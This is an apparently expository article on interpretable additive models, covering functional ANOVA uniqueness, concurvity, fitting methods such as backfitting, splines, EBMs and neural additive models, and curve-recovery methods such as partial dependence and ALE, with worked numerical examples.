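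Under these conditions, every function with finite variance has exactly one hierarchically orthogonal decomposition. But Il Idrissi and colleagues note that a different rule for separating the components could lead to a different decomposition. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018) likewise states that the expansion is unique once the analyst fixes a single input distribution.

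Most of this does not affect an exactly additive function. Its shape functions, centred to average zero, satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, so they are its main effects under every distribution that meets the conditions. Changing the distribution only shifts them vertically.

### Explicit formulas from 2026

These results show that the components exist but don't give a formula for them. Two papers from 2026 supply one, and the AND table illustrates the idea behind it. In each row of that table, the pure interaction is a constant divided by the cell's weight, with a plus sign where the inputs agree and a minus sign where they differ. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the constant is about 0.032, and dividing it by 0.7 and 0.1 gives the 0.045 and 0.318. Averaging a row multiplies each entry by its weight, which cancels the division and leaves the constant once with a plus sign and once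 with a minus sign, so the average is zero.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of inputs with any number of categories. The method builds every component from signed patterns divided by the probability of the corresponding combination of values, and solves a system of linear equations for the coefficients. Solving exactly for all components is practical up to about 10,000 combinations.

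In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) handle continuous inputs by replacing the signs with Legendre polynomials, whose non-constant members integrate to zero from −1 to 1. They multiply together one non-constant polynomial for each input in a group, then divide the product by the group's probability density. The density cancels in the average as before, and integrating over any input that a smaller group lacks gives zero, so the functions are hierarchically orthogonal. They prove that these functions form a Riesz basis, meaning that every function with finite variance has a unique expansion in them and that small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients. The proof still requires the inputs to lie in a box and their density there to stay between two positive bounds.

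Decomposing a black box then means regressing its outputs on these functions. In the second paper, Ferrere and colleagues tried this on neural networks and boosted trees for six standard datasets. The figures below are R², the fraction of the variance in the black box's output that the retained terms reproduce.

| Dataset (number of inputs) | Terms retained | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
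| Census Income (14) | one-input | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Superconductivity (81) | one-input | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| California Housing (8) | one-input for the network, up to two for the trees | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Bike Sharing (8) | up to two inputs | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Electrical Grid (12) | up to two inputs | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Pima Indian Diabetes (8) | up to two inputs | 0.99 | 0.85 |

When the regression used only one-input terms, R² estimates the additive share under the data's own distribution. The neural network for census income was therefore close to additive for people like those in the census. Some of the unexplained variance comes from the estimator's own error. On California Housing, Ferrere and colleagues also decomposed a neural additive model, which has one small network per input and no interactions. Its true additive share is 1, but they recovered only 0.94. They describe the estimator as a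 proof of concept and give no theory of its statistical error.

Results varied much more in the categorical experiments. One-input terms reproduced essentially all of the model output for identifying poisonous mushrooms, 45% for the board game Connect-4, 36% for matches of the computer game Dota 2, and 0.3% for poker hands. The poker result makes sense because the value of a hand depends almost entirely on how its cards combine.

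Ferrere and colleagues also decomposed a digit classifier on 60,000 images with black-or-white pixels. One-pixel terms explained 54% of the variance in the predicted probability of a 3, and 10,000 basis functions, including ones for neighbouring pixels, explained 86%. These figures are for real handwriting, whereas Hoyt and Owen computed their mean dimensions with pixels sampled independently. They suggest that a sum of one-pixel terms misses nearly half of the variance for this network and output.

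In data like these, most combinations of values never occur. The mushroom data have 22 inputs and about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, of which 8,124 appear. The formula still gives a decomposition, but generally not a unique one. For example, if two yes/no inputs are always equal, we can attribute their whole effect to either one. Ferrere and colleagues choose the simplest available terms first, so one-input terms take precedence over interactions, which is a sensible convention but not one we can confirm from the data.

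### Concurvity

When two inputs are always equal, the split is ambiguous even in a model without interactions, because any function added to one main effect can be subtracted from the other. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani named the general problem *concurvity*. Concurvity is perfect when some one-input functions, not all zero, add up to a constant at every data point. Adding any multiple of those functions to the model's shape functions, and adjusting the model's constant term to match, leaves every prediction on the data unchanged. When the sum is only nearly constant, the predictions barely change, so noise or the random starting point can determine which curves training produces.

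The split can be ambiguous even when the inputs have zero correlation. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is a standard normal variable and x₂ is its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but a model can reproduce the target x₂ either from x₂ directly or from the absolute value of x₁. Forecasting software can have the same problem when it adds a daily cycle to a weekly one. Any pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a flexible weekly curve can contain a daily pattern that the daily curve cancels.

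Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training of additive models. For p inputs it is the average absolute correlation between pairs of shape functions,

R = 2/(p(p − 1)) · Σ |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|,

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. Training minimises the prediction error plus λR, and the analyst chooses λ. The penalty works because uncorrelated functions can't cancel. The variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so if the sum is constant, each function must be constant too.

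Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models on California Housing with the penalty and 60 without. The penalty lowered R from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the typical test error by roughly 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. It nearly flattened the curves for the number of households and the population, which largely cancelled each other out in the models trained without it. The importance of most inputs also varied less between runs with the penalty.

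But the data often do not support the split that the penalty produces. When Siems and colleagues gave a model two identical inputs, the penalised model relied on one or the other, and which one was not consistent. Longitude and latitude showed a similar pattern in the California data, where the importance of each formed two clusters across runs. Each model is easier to read, but two runs can still attribute the same effect to different inputs. The penalty can also remove real structure. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are correlated, the correct shape functions are also correlated, and the penalty pushes the model away from them.

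### Which distribution should the analyst use?

Even if each input distribution gives a unique decomposition, the analyst has to choose the distribution. The main candidates are the data's own distribution, which keeps the correlations between inputs, and one in which the inputs vary independently.

Hooker argues for using the data's own distribution because common diagnostics can overemphasize a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability, where machine learning models may extrapolate poorly. If a centre has no 140 m² houses, a chart that averages over such houses there partly reflects predictions that nobody will ever use. Lengerich and colleagues also consider the true data distribution the correct one, although they concede that it is seldom known. They compare uniform weights, observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and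 colleagues defend using the observed frequencies because the model learned from that sample and was never exposed to the true distribution.

An analyst who wants to know about the function may let the inputs vary freely, because correlation is a property of the data. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend keeping the dependence if it is inherent in the phenomenon being modelled. To isolate pure interactions, however, they use an independent copy of the inputs, in which each input keeps its own distribution but no longer depends on the others. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) similarly states its uniqueness result for an independent version of the input distribution. With independent inputs, the parts can also be written as explicit averages again, and their variances add up.

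Suppose a model computes AND for ten people, seven with both inputs at 0 and one in each of the other three cells. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 for everybody, while leaving x₂ alone, raises the average output by 0.2, because only two of the ten have x₂ = 1. This is the step under independence, and it measures the effect of changing an input. The additive function that best fits the outputs for these ten people as they are has a step of 0.364. The independent version is better for predicting the effect of a change, as long as the model is reliable at the combinations that the change creates. The data's own distribution is better for summarising how a model behaves on the cases it actually handles.

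The choice matters most when comparing two populations. According to *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), the functional ANOVA can make outcomes appear to respond differently to the inputs in two populations even when the response is identical. For example, AND has a step of 0.5 in a population where the four input combinations are equally common, but 0.364 in one where 70% of people have both inputs at 0. Decomposing both models under one shared distribution removes this false difference.

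## Fitting an additive model directly to data

So far, the function has been either known or available to query. An analyst who fits an additive model directly has only a table of examples, each with its inputs and a recorded outcome (a *label*), such as a house's sale price. The analyst looks for the constant and the shape functions that best predict the labels. The main methods differ in the kind of curve they use and in how they keep the curves from fitting noise in the labels.

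### Backfitting

Estimating each curve separately gives the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. Suppose six houses sold at exactly the prices in the first price table:

| Floor area | Distance | Houses sold | Price (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 1 km | 2 | 270 |
| 60 m² | 5 km | 1 | 200 |
| 100 m² | 1 km | 1 | 380 |
| 100 m² | 5 km | 2 | 310 |

The extra 40 m² in the large houses are worth 110. Comparing the averages, 247 for the small houses and 333 for the large ones, gives only 87 because most of the large houses are farther from the centre.

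*Backfitting* corrects for this by estimating the curves in turn, each time after subtracting the others:

1. Set the constant to the average price, 290, and both shape functions to zero.
2. Subtract the constant and the current distance effect from each price. Average the remainders for each floor area, and use these averages as the new shape function for floor area.
3. Subtract the constant and the new area effect from each price, and average the remainders for each distance to get the new shape function for distance.
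4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the curves stop changing.

| Round | 60 m² and 100 m² | 1 km and 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −43.3, +43.3 | +31.1, −31.1 |
| 2 | −53.7, +53.7 | +34.6, −34.6 |
| 3 | −54.9, +54.9 | +35.0, −35.0 |
| Limit | −55, +55 | +35, −35 |

The estimates converge to 110 for the extra floor area and 70 for the shorter distance, as in the original table. The error shrinks threefold at each step because the correlation between the two inputs has magnitude 1/3. With uncorrelated inputs, one round would be enough. With two identical inputs, the procedure would assign the whole effect to whichever it fitted first and a flat line to the other, which is the concurvity problem again.

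Few houses have exactly the same floor area, so on real data the averaging step uses houses of similar size. Any smoother, meaning a method of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points, can be used for this step. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) credits Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani with promoting this combination of additive models and simple smoothers, and lists Breiman and Friedman's "alternating conditional expectations" of 1985 as closely related to backfitting.

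Yes-or-no outcomes need one more loop, because the labels are 0 or 1 but the curves must add up to log-odds. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, describe the usual procedure, called local scoring. If the current model gives an example the probability p, local scoring replaces its label y with

current log-odds + (y − p) / (p(1 − p))

and gives the example the weight p(1 − p). A house with a probability of 50% gets the value +2 if it sold and −2 if it did not. Backfitting these values gives new curves, which give new probabilities, and the loop starts again.

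### Penalized splines

A *spline* is a curve made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join smoothly at points called knots. With enough knots it can follow almost any pattern, including noise. The standard remedy is to charge for curvature. The method chooses the constant and the curves that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − c − Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ))² + Σⱼ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx.

The first part is the squared prediction error over the examples i. The second part adds up the squared second derivative of each curve, which is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that bends sharply. If λⱼ is zero, the curve for input j can fit the noise. If every λⱼ is very large, the curves become straight lines and the model becomes linear regression.

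Each spline is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, so only the weights are unknown. Simon Wood's lecture slides on generalized additive models express the problem for a single curve as minimising ‖y − Xβ‖² + λβᵀSβ, where X contains the values of the basis functions, β the weights, and S the curvature penalty. With several curves, β contains the weights for all of them. For given values of λ, solving one system of linear equations gives all the curves at once. The analyst chooses λ with a criterion such as generalized cross-validation, which estimates the error on new examples.

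A penalty of this kind assumes that effects change gradually. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the popular *P-spline* version, which replaces the integral with squared second differences of neighbouring coefficients, (θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)². The penalty is 0 for four coefficients that rise evenly from 0 to 1, but 2 for the coefficients 0, 0, 1, 1, which jump in the middle. If a tax rule makes prices jump at 100 m², a heavily penalized spline will therefore show a gradual rise instead of a jump.

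### Boosted trees

The *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) presents as part of a software package, builds each input's shape function from small decision trees. A tree that uses only one input splits that input's range at a few points and predicts one value for each piece. As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes it, training first sorts each input's values into bins. It then grows a shallow tree on the first input, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small *learning rate*, and adds them to that input's shape function. The next tree uses only the second input and fits the remaining error. After the last input, training returns to the first and repeats the cycle many times.

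For the six houses, the first tree gives the same area effect as the first step of backfitting, ±43.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the area curve moves only to ±4.3. The distance tree then gives ±18.1, and the distance curve moves to ±1.8. The curves end up at the same limits as in backfitting, ±55 for area and ±35 for distance, but they approach them together.

This matters most when inputs overlap. If two inputs are identical, a learning rate of 0.1 assigns about 53% of the effect to the first and 47% to the second, while a rate of 0.01 splits it almost exactly in half. *InterpretML* gives this as the reason for using a very low rate, which makes the order of the inputs nearly irrelevant, but an even split is still only a convention.

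The finished curves are step functions (*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, 2025), so an EBM can represent a jump exactly, but the curves can also contain steps that are only noise. The final shape function is the mean of the curves from several EBMs trained on different subsamples (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025), which reduces these noisy steps. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) attributes the EBM's advantage over older additive models to the fine detail its trees pick up.

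To make a prediction, the program looks up one value per curve and adds them. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) works through a made-up case with contributions of −0.36 and 0.13 from two inputs and 0.25 from their pair term. The sum is 0.02 in log-odds, or a probability of 50.5%. (The paper gives the sum as −0.02 and therefore gets 49.5%, an error that any reader with a pencil can find.)

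### One small network per input

A *neural additive model* uses a separate neural network for each shape function. Each network takes one number and returns one number. A typical network has three hidden layers with 64, 64 and 32 units, which gives 6,401 adjustable parameters per input, according to *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*. Gradient descent adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of their sum, so training doesn't alternate between inputs.

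Thousands of parameters per curve can fit a lot of noise. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, list the usual safeguards, which include switching off entire shape functions at random during training and penalizing the average squared output of each network. Neither of these directly requires a smooth curve. Networks with the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, produce connected straight segments, so a jump appears as a short, steep slope. The original design also offered "exponential units", which produce more jagged curves and can fit even pure 0-or-1 noise. Zhang and colleagues report that later work found ordinary ReLU units better in practice.

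The curves also depend on the random starting point of training. *Neural Basis Models* found that the shape functions often diverged between runs of the same model, especially where data were thin. The paper instead trains one network that outputs about 100 basis curves and builds every shape function as a weighted sum of them. This makes the curves more stable, and by the paper's formula it needs about a fortieth of the parameters when there are 1,000 inputs. With ten inputs, the two designs are about the same size.

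Pair terms are costly for both designs. Kishimoto and colleagues found that neither could run on more than 100 inputs with all pairs included, even on a processor with 80 GB of memory. They therefore let training choose a fixed number of inputs and pairs. (A more recent alternative skips fitting altogether, and has a pretrained transformer produce the shape functions for a new table.)

### Why additivity helps with many inputs

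All these methods rely on the same statistical advantage. Suppose the function to be learned has smoothness r, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and d inputs. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the best achievable squared error from n examples is in general of order

n^(−2r/(2r+d)).

In 1985 Stone showed that spline estimates of an additive function achieve

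n^(−2r/(2r+1))

for any number of inputs. The number of inputs has disappeared from the exponent. For r = 2, ten inputs and a million examples, and ignoring constants, the squared error is about 0.02 in general and 0.000016 for an additive function. To reach 0.000016 without additivity would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ examples.

A rough calculation explains both exponents. To estimate a function at one point, average the labels of the examples in a box of width h around it. Two errors result:

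- The function varies inside the box, which contributes a squared error of order h^(2r). (For r above 2, this requires fitting a small polynomial in place of the plain average.)
- The labels are noisy, which contributes a squared error of order 1 divided by the number of examples in the box. If the inputs fill a unit cube evenly, that number is nhᵈ.

A wider box raises the first error and lowers the second. They balance at h = n^(−1/(2r+d)), which gives the general rate. In the example, the box spans 37% of the range of every input and contains only 52 examples. If the function is additive, we can subtract the other curves and then estimate each point on the remaining curve from all examples with a similar value of that one input, whatever their other inputs are. These examples form a strip that contains nh examples, so d becomes 1. The best strip covers 6.3% of the input's range and contains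 63,000 examples.

The convergence rate also stays the same for any fixed number of inputs when the additive model has a known link function. Horowitz and Mammen (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with a Link Function*, give an estimator for twice-differentiable curves whose error is of order n^(−2/5), or n^(−4/5) when squared.

The fast rate applies to the distance from the closest additive function, which is the right target only if the true function is additive. Otherwise, the total error levels off at the non-additive remainder, and more data won't reduce it. For the product x₁x₂ on [−1, 1] with independent inputs, an additive model trained on a billion examples would still predict zero everywhere. But when the remainder is small, an additive model may still be the better choice. For a ten-input function with an additive share of 97.1%, like the second price table,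 an additive model's error can't fall below 2.9% of the variance, but by the general rate, again without constants, an unrestricted method needs roughly 240,000 examples to do better. That figure is only an order of magnitude, but it suggests why additive models do well on small and medium-sized tables even when some interactions exist.

### More inputs than examples

Stone's rate holds for a fixed number of inputs as the examples accumulate. A study of gene activity might have 200 patients and 5,000 inputs, and then the errors of 5,000 separate curves add up. Ravikumar and colleagues deal with this case by assuming that only a few inputs matter. Their *sparse additive model* minimises

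½ E[(y − Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ))²] + λ Σⱼ √E[fⱼ(xⱼ)²],

with the labels centred so that no constant is needed. The square root in the penalty makes it proportional to the size of each curve. A penalty on the squared size would shrink weak curves without ever removing them, because its pull fades as a curve approaches zero. This one pulls equally hard at every size, so it can set a curve to exactly zero.

The algorithm is backfitting with an extra step. After smoothing the remainders for input j, it computes the root mean square sⱼ of the resulting curve and multiplies the curve by 1 − λ/sⱼ, or by zero if that number is negative. With λ = 10, a curve with a root mean square of 8, which might be only noise, is set to zero. In the six-house example, the root mean square of the first area curve shrinks from 43.3 to 33.3. This shrinkage makes the real curves somewhat too flat.

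Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the probability that the method selects exactly the right inputs approaches 1 as the number of examples n grows, even if the number of inputs grows as fast as e^(n^ξ) for some ξ below 3/5. They tested the method on simulated data with 150 examples and 200 inputs, only four of which had an effect. In a related simulation with 128 or 256 inputs, the chance of finding the right four rose with the number of examples in a threshold-like way, as it does for the lasso, the corresponding method for linear regression. They offer no such guarantee for choosing λ from the data, and call their criteria for doing so heuristics.

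*High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (2012) warns that its method may work poorly if the data are not additive. For example, the product of two inputs on [−1, 1] has no main effects, so the threshold removes both inputs.

### The asthma curve

The best-known argument for fitting additive models directly comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Another method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

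The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent home people who survived only because they had been admitted.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed that fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not know what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received special care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but in a single visible weight that they could change.

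Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They fitted a GA2M, built from boosted trees, with ten pair terms and a curve for each of 46 inputs. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. They proposed either deleting the curve or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero over the training data, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

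Deleting the asthma term only makes asthma neutral, however, and Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients without hospital care are at much higher risk than others. The data can't show how much higher, because these patients nearly always received the care, so a doctor has to supply the number. Retraining without the asthma input would be worse than editing the curve, because the model could then learn part of the same pattern from correlated inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease.

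Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive treatment is again the reason. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patients had values in that range because the database recorded normal rates as 0, as it did for 91% of patients.

Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. A spline model fitted to the same data missed these jumps, and its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump, but Caruana and colleagues can't rule out that such details are due to overfitting or to correlation with other inputs. The asthma curve best illustrates why they warn against reading any of the curves as causal.

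Readability did not reduce accuracy here. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. The second task was to predict readmission within 30 days from 3,956 inputs, with about 196,000 training patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model (GAM) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
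| With pair terms (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosting) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Replacing straight lines with curves brought most of the improvement over logistic regression, and the pair terms added less than 0.004 in both tasks.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Two medical datasets are too few to generalise from, but broader comparisons have followed. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the additive models' accuracy competitive, according to a summary by Dimitriadis and colleagues.

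Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used far more data but compared only interpretable methods. They ran nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 yes-or-no classification datasets, with up to 50 rounds of tuning for each combination. In regression, the EBM had the best average rank, but its lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not statistically significant when they compared scores instead of ranks. In classification, the EBM was slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The EBM also stayed among the top three in regression when the methods were tested on a quarter of the outcome range that had been left out of training.

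The EBM's lead may depend partly on pair terms. An earlier study found that a neural additive method did better than the EBM, and Billa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study running the EBM without interactions.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their new spline model, CoGA2M, on TALENT, a suite of 300 datasets with published results for about 30 other methods, including the strongest black boxes. It ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multi-class classification. They describe this as the top third, although the regression rank falls just outside it. However, they did not tune CoGA2M, while the other methods were tuned extensively.

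CoGA2M contains a term for every pair of inputs, so it is not strictly an additive model. With 50 inputs, that means 1,225 heat maps as well as the 50 curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that a version with only one-input terms did worse on all the datasets they tried, but they give no figures. The TALENT ranks therefore show that a sum of one-input and two-input functions comes close to the best methods for tabular data, but not how close a sum of one-input functions alone would come.

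The same study tested the model on unfamiliar inputs. In each of 40 regression datasets, a search algorithm selected a connected region of the input space that was hard to predict from the rest. Dimitriadis and colleagues trained the models on the rest and tested them on that region. They compared CoGA2M with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on 22 of the datasets, excluding those that were too easy for both models or on which both failed. On average, CoGA2M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's. The one-tailed p-value was 0.006 with a bootstrap over datasets and 0.023 with a t-test.

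The average difference depends heavily on a few datasets because R² has no lower limit. The largest difference, 2.1, comes from a dataset of laptop prices on which both models had a negative R² in the missing region. The study's own rule should have excluded this dataset. Without it, the average difference falls to 0.158, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The study did exclude two datasets on computer activity where both models failed but CoGA2M did far worse, with an R² of −111 and −232 against about −5.5 for LightGBM. Including those two would reverse the sign of the average difference.

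Counting the datasets on which each model did better is safer than averaging the results. CoGA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets and was more accurate in the missing region on 16, but its occasional failures were much larger. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smoothness of splines, although they set the weight of their smoothness penalty to zero, so any smoothness came from the form of the splines themselves. They also noticed that some fitted curves and surfaces bend sharply in regions without data.

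## Recovering the parts of a fitted model by averaging and by regression

The methods in the previous section learn from recorded outcomes, such as sale prices. To describe an existing model, an analyst needs only some inputs and the model's output for each. The outputs contain no noise, and the analyst can request more of them, even for combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects turn these outputs into curves by averaging, and additive distillation does so by regression. If the model is exactly additive, all three methods recover its shape functions given enough queries or data. Otherwise, they can return different curves for the same model.

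### Partial dependence

Let F be the black box and suppose there are n rows of data. The *partial dependence* of F on input j at a value z is the average output after setting input j to z in every row:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ with input j set to z).

Doing this for K values of z takes Kn queries and gives a curve. Jerome Friedman introduced the method in 2001.

This example uses the first price table as F and the six houses from the backfitting example as the data. Three of the houses are at 1 km and three are at 5 km. Setting every floor area to 60 m² gives three outputs of 270 and three of 200, which average 235. Setting every floor area to 100 m² gives an average of 345. The difference of 110 is the correct value of the extra 40 m².

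The same thing happens with any additive function. If F is a constant plus shape functions, then PDⱼ(z) is fⱼ(z) plus the constant plus the averages of the other shape functions, and only fⱼ(z) depends on z. Correlation between the inputs doesn't matter, because the average for every z uses the same rows. One row would be enough to recover the shape of fⱼ, since using more rows changes the shape of PDⱼ only when inputs interact.

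To put F back together, the analyst subtracts each curve's average, sums the curves, and adds the average output once. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) points out that without the subtraction, the curves for p inputs would add up to about p times the average output. If the inputs are independent, each centred curve is also that input's main effect in the functional ANOVA, whether or not F is additive.

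Another method is to average F only over the rows where input j is close to z. This estimates the *conditional mean*, E[F | xⱼ = z]. The resulting plot is usually called a "marginal plot", a name Tan and colleagues call counter-intuitive because the plot uses the conditional distribution of the other inputs. If the inputs are correlated, the conditional mean can give the wrong part for input j even when F is additive. For the six houses, it gives the misleading difference of 87 from the backfitting example instead of 110.

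### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence evaluates F even at combinations of inputs that may not exist. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) to avoid this. The procedure for input j is as follows:

1. Divide the range of the input into K intervals that contain equal numbers of rows.
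2. For each row, query F twice, with input j at the lower and at the upper edge of the row's interval and the other inputs unchanged. Take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that ends at z. This sum is the height of the curve at z.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

For a smooth function and very narrow intervals, this becomes

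ALEⱼ(z) = ∫ E[∂F/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = t] dt − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the input up to z.

Like the conditional mean, ALE uses only rows whose value of input j is close to the value being evaluated. But it compares two outputs for the same row, with input j set to the upper and lower edges of an interval, so the other inputs' contributions cancel if the function is additive. Each difference is then fⱼ(upper edge) − fⱼ(lower edge), and the differences add up to the true shape function, up to a constant. The result is exact at the interval edges, so narrower intervals give more detail as long as each one contains data.

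ALE also needs fewer queries than partial dependence. It takes 2n queries regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence takes 25 times as many when K = 50. For the joint effect of two inputs on a 50-by-50 grid, Apley gives the ratio as 625.

### Additive distillation

The regression approach fits an additive model to the outputs. It chooses the constant h₀ and the shape functions hⱼ that minimise

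(1/n) Σᵢ (F(xᵢ) − h₀ − Σⱼ hⱼ(xᵢⱼ))².

The black box is the *teacher* and the additive model is the *student*. The student can be built from splines, boosted trees or small neural networks, and it is trained on the teacher's output instead of the label. If the teacher is a classifier, the student usually learns its log-odds. The method queries the teacher once per row.

If F is additive, its shape functions give zero error, so any student that is flexible enough to represent them and minimises the error reproduces F on every row. The student's curves are then correct up to constants, provided that the data have no perfect concurvity. For example, if two inputs are always equal in the data, regression can't show which one F uses, but partial dependence and ALE can, because they change one input while holding the other fixed.

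If F isn't additive, the student estimates the closest additive function under the data distribution. The student's error on new rows, divided by the variance of F, estimates the fraction of F's variance that no additive function can reproduce.

### One product, four curves

The methods disagree when F has interactions and the inputs are correlated. Take F = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. Among cases with a given x₁, the average of x₂ is rx₁ and the average of x₂² is r²x₁² + 1 − r². This is enough to work out each curve for x₁, up to a constant:

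- For partial dependence, x₁ is fixed at z while x₂ varies freely. The average output is z times the average of x₂, which is 0, so the curve is flat.
- The conditional mean is z times the average of x₂ among cases with x₁ = z, which gives rz².
- For ALE, the slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages rt among cases with x₁ = t. Integrating rt up to z gives rz²/2. (Apley discusses the same example but prints r(x₁² − 1), which is twice what the paper's own definition gives.)
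- For least squares, each curve must be the conditional mean of whatever the other curve leaves unexplained, so g₁(x₁) = E[x₁x₂ − g₂(x₂) | x₁] up to a constant. By symmetry, we can try ax₁² and ax₂². The right-hand side is then rx₁² − ar²x₁² plus a constant, so a = r − ar², which gives a = r/(1 + r²).

Backfitting solves the least-squares equations by updating one curve at a time. With r = 0.5, the first curve for x₁ is the conditional mean, 0.5x₁². The first curve for x₂ is then 0.375x₂², and the next update changes the curve for x₁ to about 0.406x₁². With further updates, both coefficients approach 0.4.

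The additive share follows from two variances. The variance of x₁x₂ is 1 + r², and the variance of x₁² + x₂² is 4(1 + r²). The best additive approximation therefore has variance 4a²(1 + r²) = 4r²/(1 + r²), and dividing by the variance of F gives

additive share = 4r²/(1 + r²)².

This is 0 for independent inputs, 0.64 for a correlation of 0.5, and close to 1 when the inputs are almost equal, because x₁x₂ is then almost x₁². The table gives the curves for r = 0.5 and the share of F's variance that their sum reproduces.

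| Method | Curve for x₁ | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0% |
| ALE | 0.25x₁² | 55% |
| Least squares | 0.4x₁² | 64% |
| Conditional mean | 0.5x₁² | 60% |

These curves are all correct, but they measure different things. Partial dependence shows how the average output would change if we set x₁ to the same value for every case. Here the average would not change, because the effects at positive and negative x₂ cancel. The conditional mean is the best guess of the output for a case if we know only its x₁. The least-squares curve is the one to use if the reader will add the curves for the different inputs to approximate F.

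ALE shows how the output responds to small changes in x₁ among the cases that have each value. A small increase in x₁ usually raises the output where x₁ is 2, because x₂ averages 1 there, and usually lowers it where x₁ is −2. These local responses don't add up to the effect of a large change on any one case. For a case with x₂ = 1, going from x₁ = −2 to x₁ = 2 raises the output by 4, although the ALE curve has the same height at both points.

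Apley thinks the choice between a flat curve and a parabola matters little in practice here, because nobody should interpret main effects on their own when there is a strong interaction. But someone looking at a single chart may not know there is one. Comparing two methods helps, because partial dependence and ALE agree for every additive function. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, F has interactions. Agreement doesn't rule out interactions, though, since both curves are flat for x₁x₂ with independent inputs.

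### Predictions where there are no data

Correlated inputs cause a second problem for partial dependence, because it uses the model's predictions in regions without training data. In one of Apley's examples, 200 points lie close to the line x₁ = x₂, and the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂². A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted these points well. Its ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, but its partial dependence curves were far off. At x₁ = 0.2, partial dependence averages over all values of x₂, including large ones that never occur with a small x₁. The tree had no training data for those combinations and greatly overestimated the outcome there.

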